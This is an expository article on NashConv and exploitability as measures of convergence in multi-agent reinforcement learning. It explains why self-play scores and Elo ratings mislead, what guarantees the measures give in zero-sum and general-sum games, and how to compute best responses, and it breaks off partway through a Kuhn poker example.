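# Exploitability and NashConv as measures of convergence in multi-agent training

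## Why scores do not show whether agents trained together have converged

In multi-agent training, several AI agents learn at the same time in a shared environment, and each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. Researchers use two closely related measures, NashConv and exploitability, to judge whether such training has converged. For an agent that learns alone, its score is often enough to judge this. But when agents train against one another, their scores can stay flat while their behaviour keeps changing, or keep changing when their behaviour is already close to the best available.

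### Games, policies and equilibria

A *game* is a situation in which two or more players choose actions and each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices, such as two petrol stations setting prices on the same road. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the player can distinguish, such as "match the other station's price on weekdays and undercut it at weekends". A *policy profile* consists of one policy for each player, such as the pricing rules of both stations.

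A player's *information state* is everything it has observed so far, and its action can depend only on that. A poker player sees her own cards and the bets, so two deals that differ only in her opponent's hand put her in the same information state. Rock-paper-scissors also hides information. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019), in *OpenSpiel*, the paper accompanying a software library of games and learning algorithms, describe an equivalent version in which the players take turns. The first player writes a choice on a piece of paper and lays it face down, then the second player does the same. Because the first choice is hidden, the second player cannot tell which of three positions she is in.

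A *best response* is a policy that earns a player the most while all the other players' policies stay fixed. If a friend you want to meet always goes to the café at noon, your best response is to go at noon too. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player is playing a best response, so nobody gains by switching alone. A game may have several Nash equilibria. For example, everyone driving on the left, as in Britain, is one, and everyone driving on the right, as in France, is another.

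In a *zero-sum* game the payoffs always add up to zero, as in a bet between two friends, where one wins what the other loses. The payoffs in a *general-sum* game don't have to add up to zero. The petrol stations, for example, can both lose money in a price war or both do well without one.

*Self-play* means training an agent against current or past copies of itself. A *population* is a set of trained policies played as a mixture, which means that one policy is drawn according to stated probabilities before each game and used for the whole game. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the choice from a population as a game in its own right, the "meta-game", in which a single move is the choice of an entire policy.

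### Rock-paper-scissors in self-play

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action a third of the time. Suppose self-play starts from an agent that mostly plays rock. Training reinforces whatever beats the current copy, so the agent plays paper more often. Once it mostly plays paper, scissors earns the most, and once it mostly plays scissors, rock does. The agent therefore returns to mostly playing rock, even though it improved against its current opponent at every step.

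Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, trace the problem to self-play's assumption that an agent which beats its latest predecessor will also beat the earlier ones. This holds in a *transitive* game, where A beating B and B beating C implies that A beats C. The assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. If self-play produces agents that play rock, paper, scissors and then rock again, the last agent beats the scissors agent just before it but loses to the earlier paper agent.

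The average score stays at zero throughout training because both players use the same policy and the rules treat them alike. An agent that always plays rock averages zero against a copy of itself, and so does the equilibrium policy. The score curve is therefore flat whatever the agent learns.

Reward curves can also mislead when two agents are trained separately rather than as copies of one agent. *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sidahmed and Chavdarova, 2024) compares two pairs of agents trained on rock-paper-scissors, and the pair with the steadier rewards ended up further from equilibrium. That pair trained for 60,000 episodes of 25 rounds each with a standard algorithm called MADDPG. Its rewards flattened out late in training, which most people would take as a sign of convergence, but the agents were repeating the same action and tying,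 so any opponent who noticed could easily beat them. The second pair trained with a modified algorithm that periodically averages each network with an older snapshot of itself. Its rewards had not settled by the end, yet the agents were using all three actions in nearly the equilibrium proportions.

Sidahmed and Chavdarova could tell that their rock-paper-scissors agents were badly trained because the game's equilibrium is known, so they could measure each policy's distance from it. They also measured the size of the gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the networks, but found no clear sign of convergence for either algorithm. In a larger environment called Physical Deception, where a team tries to mislead an adversary about which landmark is the target, they used the adversary's win rate instead and treated values near one half as a sign of equilibrium. That is hard to reconcile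 with their own result, since the badly trained rock-paper-scissors agents also had an even record.

Self-play does not always cycle. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) accept that simple self-play can produce policies that lose as badly as possible to the right opponent. But over 7,000 training runs on five games with hidden information, including a version of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's marks, generic learning methods did at least as well as algorithms built on procedures that provably reach equilibrium. Their performance depended on a stronger push towards randomness than is usual for agents that learn alone. Rudolph and colleagues are cautious about generalising the result, since four of the five games resemble one another. They compared the methods by computing how much a worst-case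 opponent would win against each final policy, because the self-play score would have been the same in the good runs and the bad ones.

Win rates can also mislead in games that allow draws. *PyTAG* (2024), which describes training agents on tabletop games, reports self-play win rates close to 50% for most of them, including the card game Exploding Kittens. In tic-tac-toe, however, the win rate fell almost to zero as the agents got better, because two competent players draw. Someone who didn't know the game could easily mistake that drop for a collapse in performance.

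### What a flat curve means for an agent that learns alone

An agent learning by itself to balance a pole faces the same physics throughout training. If its reward rises and then levels off, the training procedure has probably stopped finding improvements, though the policy it found may not be the best one. The environment does not adapt to what the agent learns, so a policy that earns a given reward now will earn the same reward later.

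When several agents learn together, each agent's return depends on the other players' policies, which can change during training. Lanctot and colleagues point out that an agent therefore cannot maximise its return in isolation. A flat stretch in the score curve might mean that no agent can improve. It might equally mean that both sides are improving at the same rate, or that neither has yet found the move that breaks the stalemate.

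*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) shows how long a winning counter-strategy can take to appear. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers trained by self-play in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders had learned to build shelters out of boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to jump in, and by about 110 million, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. The researchers believed this would be the last stage. Then, at 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it and ride it to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

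For well over 200 million episodes, locking the ramps away looked like a complete defence, even to the team that designed the environment. The reward also did not reliably track the agents' discoveries. Baker and colleagues note that the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to counter box-riding, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

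### Ratings depend on who is in the pool

If scores against a training partner are uninformative, an obvious remedy is to play the agent against many others and compute a rating. The usual choice is Elo, the system used in chess tournaments. The difference between two players' ratings gives the predicted odds of a match, so a player with a 400-point lead is favored ten to one. After each match, the ratings change in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted results.

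Elo ratings predict results only from the differences between players' ratings, so, as *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) points out, adding 1,000 points to everybody changes no predictions. That study could use MoHex as the zero point of its scale because MoHex plays the board game Hex perfectly on boards up to nine by nine. Most games that people train agents on have no perfect player to use this way, and a rising Elo curve then shows only that newer agents do better against the pool than older ones did.

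Elo also assumes transitivity. Rock, paper and scissors all receive the same rating, so Elo predicts a one-half chance of winning for every match, but paper always beats rock. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) found the same failure among two versions of AlphaGo, one using its value network and the other its policy network, and an independent Go program called Zen.

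| Match | Actual win rate of the first-named | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The three programs form a cycle, and Elo picks the wrong winner in two of the three matches.

Elo can fit every win rate if and only if, for any three agents, A's odds of beating C equal A's odds of beating B multiplied by B's odds of beating C. Cycles violate this condition, but agents with a clear order can violate it too. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives the example of three agents where A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. Multiplying the odds would put A's chance against C at about 57%. No set of ratings fits all three win rates, and how the error is spread among them depends on which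 matches dominate the data. Adding near-copies of one agent can quickly make the predictions worse.

Copies of an agent can also change the ranking. If one rock player, one paper player and one scissors player each play the others once, each has one win and one loss. When a second scissors player joins, rock wins two of its three matches and paper wins one of three. Rock now ranks first, although its play has not changed. This matters in training because a pool of saved agents from one run is likely to contain many near-duplicates. Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) proposed Nash averaging, which weights agents by an equilibrium of the meta-game so that adding redundant copies changes nothing. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that the same problem now affects ratings of language models, where many prompts test overlapping skills. It also notes that a later extension of Nash averaging to general-sum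 games with many players does not guarantee immunity to copies.

But reweighting cannot supply an opponent that is missing from the pool. In a pool containing only rock and paper, rock loses every match and looks worthless. Once scissors is added, rock makes up a third of the equilibrium strategy. In the 2019 paper, Balduzzi and colleagues conclude more generally that an agent that seems to be beaten outright may always belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed.

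How much this matters depends on the game. The same paper proves that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, and observes that few games consist of only one. Even chess, for which Arpad Elo designed his rating system, has a cyclic part. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in records of human games from two online servers. Cycles were most common around middling strength and rarer towards the extremes, a distribution that resembles a spinning top.

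### What one player could still gain

In general-sum games, scores are free to change because one side's gain need not be another's loss, but they are no easier to interpret. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), a study of agents harvesting a shared resource, argues that no single number adequately tracks such a system. It uses four measures: the total reward, how equally the agents share it, how late in the episode they are still collecting it, and how rarely they attack one another. These describe how the group is doing. A group can do well on all four even when one member would do better by taking more than its share, and an agent that is still learning may later discover this.

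Scores, win rates, ratings and group totals record results among existing policies, but whether training has converged depends on policies that nobody has tried yet. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock and an agent that plays the equilibrium both average zero against their own copies. An opponent who switched to paper would win one point per round against the first but average zero against the second. NashConv and exploitability measure how much a player could gain by changing only its own policy if training stopped now.

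## Defining the measures and relating them to distance from equilibrium

What a player could still gain is the difference between two payoffs: the one it gets now, and the most it could get if only its own policy changed. Write π for the policy profile, πᵢ for player i's policy and π₋ᵢ for the policies of all the other players. The player's current expected payoff is uᵢ(π), an average over the chance events in the game and the randomness in the policies. Let bᵢ(π₋ᵢ) be its expected payoff if it plays a best response to the others instead. The player's *deviation gain* is

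δᵢ(π) = bᵢ(π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π).

A deviation gain cannot be negative, because a player can always keep the policy it has. There may be several best responses, but they all earn the same, so it doesn't matter which one goes into the formula. *NashConv* is the sum of the deviation gains of all n players, and *exploitability* is their average:

NashConv(π) = δ₁(π) + δ₂(π) + … + δₙ(π)

Exploitability(π) = NashConv(π) / n

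The OpenSpiel paper (Lanctot et al.) defines the measures this way, but uses exploitability only for two-player constant-sum games. Both measures are zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

In an *epsilon-equilibrium*, no player's deviation gain exceeds ε. A NashConv of at most ε guarantees this, since no single gain can be larger than the sum. An exploitability of at most ε guarantees only that no gain exceeds nε, because one player's gain might make up the whole sum.

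In some games, a player may have no best response. If one petrol station charges 1.50 and every driver goes to the cheaper station, the other station does better at 1.499 than at 1.49, and better still at 1.4999. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) studies games with continuous choices like this one and defines the gain using the least upper bound of what the player could earn, which exists whenever the payoffs are bounded.

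### The two-player zero-sum form

In a two-player zero-sum game, u₁(π) and u₂(π) cancel when the two gains are added, which leaves

NashConv(π) = b₁(π₂) + b₂(π₁).

So computing NashConv takes only the two best-response payoffs, without playing the trained policies against each other. If the players' payoffs add up to a constant k instead of zero, k must be subtracted from the sum of the best-response payoffs. Chess scoring, with 1 for a win, one half for a draw and 0 for a loss, has k = 1. Without the subtraction, a pair of policies at equilibrium would get a NashConv of 1 instead of 0.

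Optimisation papers usually write the same quantity in terms of player 1's payoffs alone. Let w₁(π₁) be what player 1 earns with π₁ against the opponent strategy that minimises its payoff. Since player 2 wins what player 1 loses, b₂(π₁) = −w₁(π₁), and NashConv becomes b₁(π₂) − w₁(π₁). This is called the *duality gap*, and *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2024) uses it to define how accurate a solution is.

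Suppose both players in rock-paper-scissors choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against this policy, rock wins as often as it loses, so it averages 0. Paper wins half its games and loses a quarter, so it averages 0.25. Scissors averages −0.25. Both players currently average 0, so each could gain 0.25 by always playing paper. NashConv is therefore 0.5 and exploitability is 0.25.

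Now suppose player 2 chooses all three actions equally often, while player 1 keeps its rock-heavy policy. Player 1 then can't earn more than 0 on average, so its deviation gain is zero. Player 2 could still gain 0.25 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 0.25 and exploitability is 0.125.

Player 2's gain measures how much more it could win by exploiting the weakness in player 1's policy. The gain does not mean that player 2 needs more training, because player 2 already plays the equilibrium policy, which no opponent can beat on average.

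Computing exploitability separately for each policy shows which one is weak. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, describes the traditional definition for two-player zero-sum games. Every such game has a *value* v, the average payoff that player 1 gets when both players play an equilibrium. The exploitability of player 1's policy is v minus its worst-case payoff, and the exploitability of player 2's policy is −v minus its worst-case payoff. In the example, where v = 0, player 1's policy has an exploitability of 0.25 and player 2's has an exploitability of 0.

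*Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Loftin, Saha and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy's exploitability as the negative of its worst-case payoff, leaving out the value of the game. The two players' exploitabilities still add up to NashConv, but each can be misleading on its own in a game that favours one side. If player 1 wins 0.1 on average under perfect play, its perfect policy scores −0.1 and player 2's scores 0.1.

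In a game such as poker, where acting last is an advantage, an agent's exploitability is also the average amount it would lose per game to a perfect opponent if the two swapped seats after every game.

### Sums, averages and maxima

Researchers use the word "exploitability" for several different quantities. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses it for the sum of both players' gains in a two-player game. The OpenSpiel paper (2019), which has the same first author, divides the sum by the number of players. Martin and Sandholm use the undivided sum. Ganzfried, who studies games with three or more players, uses the word for the largest gain available to any single player.

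The table shows what each convention gives for the two rock-paper-scissors examples.

| Source | Meaning of "exploitability" | Both players rock-heavy | Only player 1 rock-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanctot and colleagues (2019) | Average gain | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Lanctot and colleagues (2017) | Sum of gains | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Martin and Sandholm | Sum of gains | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ganzfried | Largest gain | 0.25 | 0.25 |
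| Loftin and colleagues | Worst-case loss of each policy | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0 |

Converting between the sum and the average means multiplying or dividing by n. If the largest gain is M, the sum is between M and nM, and finding its exact value requires the individual gains. The exception is a symmetric game in which all players use the same policy. All players then have the same gain, so the largest gain equals the average.

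With many players, the choice of measure can change the conclusion. Suppose that in one ten-player game each player could gain 0.1 by deviating, and in another a single player could gain 1 and the other nine nothing. NashConv is 1 and the average gain is 0.1 in both games, but the largest gain is ten times higher in the second.

The choice between the largest gain and the sum of gains also matters when an algorithm minimises the measure. Ganzfried ran the same method twice on three-player Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with one round of betting, using a five-card deck. The largest gain ended at 0.0236 when the method minimised it directly, and at 0.0016, about fifteen times lower, when the method minimised the sum. Ganzfried attributes the difference to the sum changing more smoothly as the policies change, so that each step gives better information about where to go next. The comparison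 covers only one game, but it suggests that it is better to train on the sum even when the goal is to reduce the maximum.

Differences in units also cause confusion. Walton and Lisy (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, reran a range of published algorithms to check whether the library reproduced their results. The original papers used exploitability, NashConv and, for poker, milliblinds per hand (a milliblind is a thousandth of the larger of the two forced bets). Walton and Lisy converted everything to the average gain before comparing. Without that step, an algorithm whose score had been divided by two would have looked twice as good as an equally strong one.

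Adding a constant to a player's payoffs leaves the gains unchanged, but doubling the payoffs doubles them. A raw value therefore means little without the scale of the game, so researchers usually divide it by the range between the best and worst possible payoffs. In Leduc poker, a small test game with six cards and two betting rounds, a player can win or lose at most 13 chips, so the range is 26. In the OpenSpiel paper by Lanctot and colleagues, the best single run shown for a group of learning algorithms reached an exploitability of around 0.2 in this game, or 0.8% of the range. The rock-heavy pair's exploitability of 0.25 is a similar raw value, but it is 12.5% of the range in rock-paper-scissors.

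In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs may be in different units, such as money for one and minutes for another, so each player's gain should be divided by that player's own payoff range before the gains are added. Because one rare, very large payoff can widen the range until every normalized gain looks tiny, it is safest to report the raw value and the range together. Episode length also matters. Two agents that always play rock have an exploitability of 1 per round, but 25 in a 25-round episode.

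### One agent against a large population

Adding up gains is impractical for thousands of interchangeable agents, such as the drivers in a city. *Mean-field games* simplify the problem by assuming a population so large that no single agent affects it. Each agent responds only to the distribution of the others, for instance the share of drivers on each road.

Wu, Laurière and colleagues (2024), in *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define exploitability for this setting. Let μ(π) be the distribution that results when everybody uses policy π, and let J(π′; μ) be the total reward of one agent who uses π′ while the population follows μ. Then

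Exploitability(π) = max J(π′; μ(π)) − J(π; μ(π)),

where the maximum runs over all policies π′ that the single agent could choose. The population's distribution is the same in both terms, because one agent's switch does not shift it.

For example, suppose commuters choose between two roads, and each road takes 10 minutes plus 20 minutes multiplied by the share of commuters on it. If everyone takes road A with probability 0.75, road A takes 25 minutes and road B takes 15, for an average of 22.5. A commuter who always took road B would save 7.5 minutes on average, so the exploitability is 7.5 minutes. If everyone chose each road half the time, both roads would take 20 minutes and the exploitability would be zero.

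This number is one agent's gain, so it corresponds to the average gain in an ordinary game and should not be multiplied by the size of the population. For small groups, it is only an approximation. With four commuters, three of them on road A, a commuter who switched from road A to road B would raise road B's time from 15 minutes to 20 and save 5 minutes rather than 10.

Wu and colleagues stress that the starting distribution of agents also matters. A policy can be an equilibrium when the agents begin evenly spread out and a poor choice when they begin crowded together, so a value of zero for one starting distribution is weak evidence of a low value for others. They also warn against a version of the measure that takes less computation because it takes the maximum only over policies from earlier in training. This version can show that learning is progressing, but not how far the policy is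 from a true best response, so it is unsuitable for comparing algorithms.

### What a low value guarantees in two-player zero-sum games

Loftin and colleagues point out that someone who trains agents by self-play cannot know which opponents the agents will face. In a two-player zero-sum game, if NashConv is at most ε, each policy earns at least the game's value minus ε against any opponent.

The proof is short. By the minimax theorem, player 1 has a policy that earns at least v on average against anyone, and player 2 has a policy that holds player 1 to at most v. Write NashConv as the duality gap and insert v:

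NashConv(π) = [b₁(π₂) − v] + [v − w₁(π₁)].

The quantity b₁(π₂) − v is non-negative because player 1 could earn at least v against π₂ by playing its equilibrium policy. Similarly, v − w₁(π₁) is non-negative because player 2 could hold π₁ to at most v by playing its equilibrium policy. Their sum is at most ε, so each is at most ε. Therefore w₁(π₁) ≥ v − ε, so player 1 never averages less than v − ε, and b₁(π₂) ≤ v + ε, so player 2 never concedes more than v + ε on average.

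The bound cannot be tightened in general. When only player 1 was rock-heavy, NashConv was 0.25, and an opponent who always plays paper beats that policy by exactly 0.25 per round. If exploitability is the average rather than the sum, a value of ε means that one policy might fall short by as much as 2ε.

The guarantee also holds when policies from different training runs are paired. If player 1's policy comes from a run with a NashConv of 0.02 and player 2's from a run with 0.03, the new pair has a NashConv of at most 0.05, because how exploitable each policy is does not depend on its training partner.

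A policy with lower exploitability can still score lower against a given opponent. In a 2017 paper, Lanctot and colleagues used Leduc poker to compare neural fictitious self-play, which learns the average of its past best responses, with their own methods, which build a population of best responses. Neural fictitious self-play ended with lower exploitability, but the population methods won more against a fixed set of opponents that included a random player. A policy close to equilibrium protects against the worst case but may win less from weak players than it could.

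### Why the guarantee fails in other games

The proof depended on player 2 being able to hurt player 1 only by helping itself. In a general-sum game, b₂(π₁) is still the most player 2 could earn, but it no longer determines what player 1 would lose. For example, NashConv is zero when everyone drives on the left and also when everyone drives on the right, but a driver who learned one convention will crash into a driver who learned the other.

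Lanctot and colleagues measured a similar effect in 2017. They trained pairs of agents on laser tag, a game in which agents score by hitting each other with a beam of light, using a different random seed for each run. Then they paired agents from different runs. On one small map, the average combined score fell from 30.44 to 20.03, a loss of 34%. On another it fell from 20.15 to 5.71, a loss of 72%. There was almost no loss in two other games, one about collecting apples and one about reaching a destination, presumably because the agents had little need to coordinate. Lanctot and colleagues did not report NashConv for these games, so some of the loss may come from incomplete training. But the driving example shows that this kind of loss can occur even when NashConv is zero.

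With three or more players, the guarantee fails even in zero-sum games. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. A player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1, and nobody pays if all three agree. When everyone always plays heads, anyone who switched alone would lose 2, so NashConv is zero. But if two players switch to tails, the one who stays with heads loses 2. This would happen without collusion if one agent came from a training run that settled on heads and the others from a run that settled on tails.

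In these games, NashConv still measures each player's incentive to change strategy while the others keep theirs, but it doesn't bound how much a player could lose if the others change strategy.

### Small gains far from equilibrium

NashConv measures possible gains in payoff, and a small possible gain does not imply that the policies resemble equilibrium policies. Researchers still often describe it as a distance from equilibrium, as Lanctot and colleagues do in the 2017 paper.

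In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each get 1 if both cooperate and 0.1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.01 and the cooperator gets 0. When both cooperate, each could gain just 0.01 by defecting, so NashConv is 0.02, or about 2% of the payoff range. However, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection. Mutual cooperation therefore has a low NashConv even though both players always choose the opposite action from the equilibrium and earn ten times as much.

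As the players move from mutual cooperation to mutual defection, NashConv first rises and then falls. If both players cooperate with probability p, it equals 2p(0.1 − 0.09p), which increases from 0.02 at p = 1 to about 0.056 at p ≈ 0.56, then decreases to 0 at p = 0.

| Probability of cooperating | NashConv |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.034 |
| 0.56 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0 |

As the two players move from cooperation to the equilibrium, NashConv nearly triples before it drops. An algorithm that started near mutual cooperation and reduced NashConv by changing the policies in small steps would therefore return to cooperation and get stuck there. Agents that maximise their own payoffs would instead move towards the equilibrium, slowly at first because defecting gains them only 0.01, then faster as the gain rises towards 0.1.

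This kind of trap cannot occur in a two-player zero-sum matrix game, where each player makes a single choice and a table gives the payoffs. *Applying Metric Regularity to Compute a Condition Measure of a Smoothing Algorithm* (Mordukhovich, Peña and Roshchina, 2010) formulates finding an equilibrium of such a game as minimising a convex function, the duality gap. Because the function is convex, a point that no small step can improve is a global minimum, and therefore an equilibrium.

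But policies can be far from equilibrium even when the gap is small. Suppose a long zero-sum game has a branch that comes up by chance once in a thousand games, where the players play matching pennies for a stake of 1. Each shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins if they match; otherwise player 2 does. Both have learned to always show heads there, but they play perfectly everywhere else.

Player 2 loses 1 whenever the branch comes up and could win 1 by switching to tails, a gain of 2. The branch comes up once in a thousand games, so Player 2's deviation gain is 0.002. Player 1 already wins every time and can gain nothing, so NashConv is 0.002. Within the branch, however, NashConv is 2, the highest value possible in matching pennies. In equilibrium, both players choose at random, and each is as far from that as it can be.

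The discount depends on why the branch is rare. If chance or the other players' policies make it rare, a deviating player cannot make it more common, so the gain shrinks in proportion to the probability of reaching it. If it is rare only because the player who would profit seldom chooses to enter it, that player's best response can enter it every time, and the full gain counts. For a branch that chance rarely opens, one can compute NashConv separately or divide the branch's contribution by the probability of reaching it. Here, dividing 0.002 by 0.001 recovers the gain of 2.

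### Turning a gain into a distance

For two-player zero-sum matrix games, there is a formula that converts NashConv into a distance. Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm introduced it while analysing an algorithm for solving such games, and Mordukhovich and colleagues state it in this form:

distance from π to the nearest equilibrium ≤ κ(A) × NashConv(π).

The distance is the straight-line distance between lists of action probabilities, and κ(A) is a number that depends only on the payoff table A. Gilpin, Peña and Sandholm proved that κ(A) is always finite, so the policies must approach the set of equilibria as NashConv goes to zero. Their proof did not show how large κ(A) could be.

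In matching pennies with a stake of 1, κ(A) is about 0.71. If both players always show heads, NashConv is 2 and the bound on their distance from equilibrium is 1.41, while the true distance is 1. Dividing every payoff by a thousand makes κ(A) a thousand times larger, so the rare branch, treated as a separate game, has a κ(A) of about 710. A NashConv of 0.002 then gives the same bound of 1.41, which excludes almost no strategy pairs.

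A large κ(A) does not require tiny payoffs throughout. Anagnostides and Sandholm give a game with three actions per player where player 2's winnings are γ if both choose their first action, 2γ if both choose their second, 1 if both choose their third and 0 otherwise. Let γ be 0.001. In equilibrium, player 2 chooses the third action less than once in a thousand games. Suppose that instead player 2 always chooses it, while player 1 always chooses its first action. NashConv is only 0.001, yet the policies are more than 0.99 away from equilibrium. Making γ smaller brings NashConv as close to zero as one likes without bringing the policies any closer. (Anagnostides and Sandholm write the formula the other way round, so their κ is one divided by κ(A), and games like this have a κ near zero.)

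Such games may be unusual. Anagnostides and Sandholm also prove that after adding a little random noise to every entry of a payoff table, the distance is, with high probability, at most NashConv times a factor that grows only polynomially with the size of the table and the inverse of the noise. This is reassuring for games whose payoffs are rough estimates, but it does not help much with rare branches, because noise in the payoffs at the end of a branch is multiplied by the probability of reaching it, just as the payoffs are.

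κ(A) is hard to find in practice. Mordukhovich and colleagues derived an exact formula for it, but they caution that the formula is not easy to evaluate and that computing numbers of this type can be as hard as solving the original problem. If a game is small enough to find κ(A), one could usually also find the equilibrium and measure the distance directly.

The situation is much worse for games with three or more players. In *On the complexity of Nash Equilibria and other Fixed Points*, Etessami and Yannakakis (2007) distinguish an epsilon-equilibrium from a strong approximation, which is a profile whose probabilities are all within ε of those in some exact equilibrium. In some games, an epsilon-equilibrium can be far from every exact equilibrium unless ε is so small that writing it down takes a number of binary digits exponential in the size of the game, a precision no training run comes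 near. They also show that, even when the permitted error is a large constant, finding a strong approximation is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem about comparing sums of square roots.

Outside two-player zero-sum games, a NashConv of 0.001 is good evidence that no agent can gain much by changing its policy alone, but it is a poor guide to how the agents behave. To find out whether they will cooperate, or which of several equilibria they have reached, one has to examine their policies.

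### When agents coordinate their choices

NashConv is calculated as if the players randomise independently, which is wrong for agents that share a signal, such as drivers at a traffic light. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing. A driver who waits gets 0. A driver who goes gets 1 if the other waits, but if both go, they crash and get −10 each. A light tells one of them, chosen at random, to go and the other to wait. Neither has a reason to disobey, since going on red means a crash and waiting on green means getting 0 instead of 1.

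Someone who recorded only how often each driver goes would find that both go half the time. If they chose independently, they would crash in a quarter of their encounters and average −2.25 each. Either could gain 2.25 by always waiting, so NashConv would be 4.5. But that value applies to drivers without a traffic light. These drivers have one, so the right measure compares what they get by obeying it with what they could get by disobeying it.

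Let σ be a probability distribution over whole policy profiles, so that a single draw determines what everyone does. There are two common measures, which differ in what a player knows when it deviates. The *coarse correlated gap* allows a player to switch to one fixed policy before learning anything about the draw:

coarse gap(σ) = sum over players i of max E[uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)],

where E averages over profiles π drawn from σ, and the maximum runs over the fixed policies π′ᵢ. The *correlated gap* lets the player see its own part of the draw first and choose a different replacement for each policy it might be given. In the formula, a rule φᵢ(πᵢ) takes the place of π′ᵢ. When the coarse gap is zero, σ is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, and when the correlated gap is zero, it is a *correlated equilibrium*. If σ draws each player's policy independently, both gaps are equal to NashConv.

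The coarse and correlated gaps differ in the self-play cycle from rock to paper to scissors, if both copies switch at the same moment and spend equally long on each action. Each action then comes up a third of the time, so a player who had to commit to one action in advance would average 0, and the coarse gap is zero. But a player who knew that its own copy was about to play rock would know that the other was too, and could win with paper. Each player could gain 1 per round this way, so the correlated gap is 2. The coarse gap can therefore be zero even when the agents are completely predictable at every moment.

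In two-player zero-sum games, the coarse gap is still useful because it equals the NashConv of the players' average policies. In the example, both average policies choose each action a third of the time, which is the equilibrium. With more players, this equality no longer holds. Ganzfried notes that in games with more than two players, counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard algorithm for poker, is guaranteed to reach a coarse correlated equilibrium but isn't guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium. In his three-player Kuhn poker experiments, the algorithm's average policies improved quickly for several hundred iterations and then got considerably worse, by both the largest gain and the sum. These results are consistent with the guarantee, which applies to the joint record of play, because averaging each player's policy separately discards the coordination in that record.

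Which measure to use depends on how the agents will act after training. If they will choose independently, NashConv is the right measure, even if the training algorithm guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium. If they will share a signal, or if their policies will be sampled together from the same iteration of a training run, a correlated gap is more appropriate. The coarse correlated gap is enough when an agent must commit before it learns anything about the signal or sample. If an agent sees its own instructions first, it can use them to predict what the others will do, so only the full correlated gap accounts for every deviation available to it.

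## Computing the exact value

Calculating NashConv exactly requires a best response for each player. A program can find one by visiting each state of the game once and working backwards from the endings. Trying every *deterministic* policy, which always takes the same action in the same information state, would also work, because no policy does better against fixed opponents than the best deterministic one. But even Leduc poker has more than 10⁸⁶ deterministic policies, as Bowling, Burch and colleagues point out in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015).

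### A worked example in one-card poker

Kuhn poker is played with a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card. Player 1 passes or bets a second chip. After a bet, player 2 either calls by matching it or folds and loses one chip. After a pass, player 2 can pass or bet, and player 1 must call or fold if player 2 bets. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins one chip from the other player, or two chips after a called bet.

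Suppose training has produced these two policies:

- Player 1 always bets with the king. With the jack, it bluffs by betting half the time, and otherwise passes and folds to any bet. With the queen, it always passes, then calls a bet half the time.
- Player 2 always bets or calls with the king and never does either with the jack. With the queen, it never bets but calls half the time.

The method below follows *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011). The program first fixes player 1's policy and looks for player 2's best response. Each of the six possible deals has a probability of 1/6. On the way down the tree, the program multiplies this by the probability of each action player 1 takes. The product, called the *reach probability*, leaves out the probabilities of player 2's actions because the program has to choose those actions.

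Suppose player 2 holds the queen and player 1 has bet. Player 1 might have the jack, with a reach probability of 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, or the king, with a reach probability of 1/6. Folding loses one chip either way, so its value is −(1/12 + 2/12) = −3/12. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, so its value is 2/12 − 4/12 = −2/12. The best response is therefore to call. These values already include the probability of reaching this situation, so the program can add them up at the root.

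| Player 2's card, player 1's action | Player 1's possible cards, with reach probabilities | Value of passing or folding | Value of betting or calling | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, pass | Queen 2/12 | −2/12 | −1/12 | −1/12 |
| Queen, pass | Jack 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
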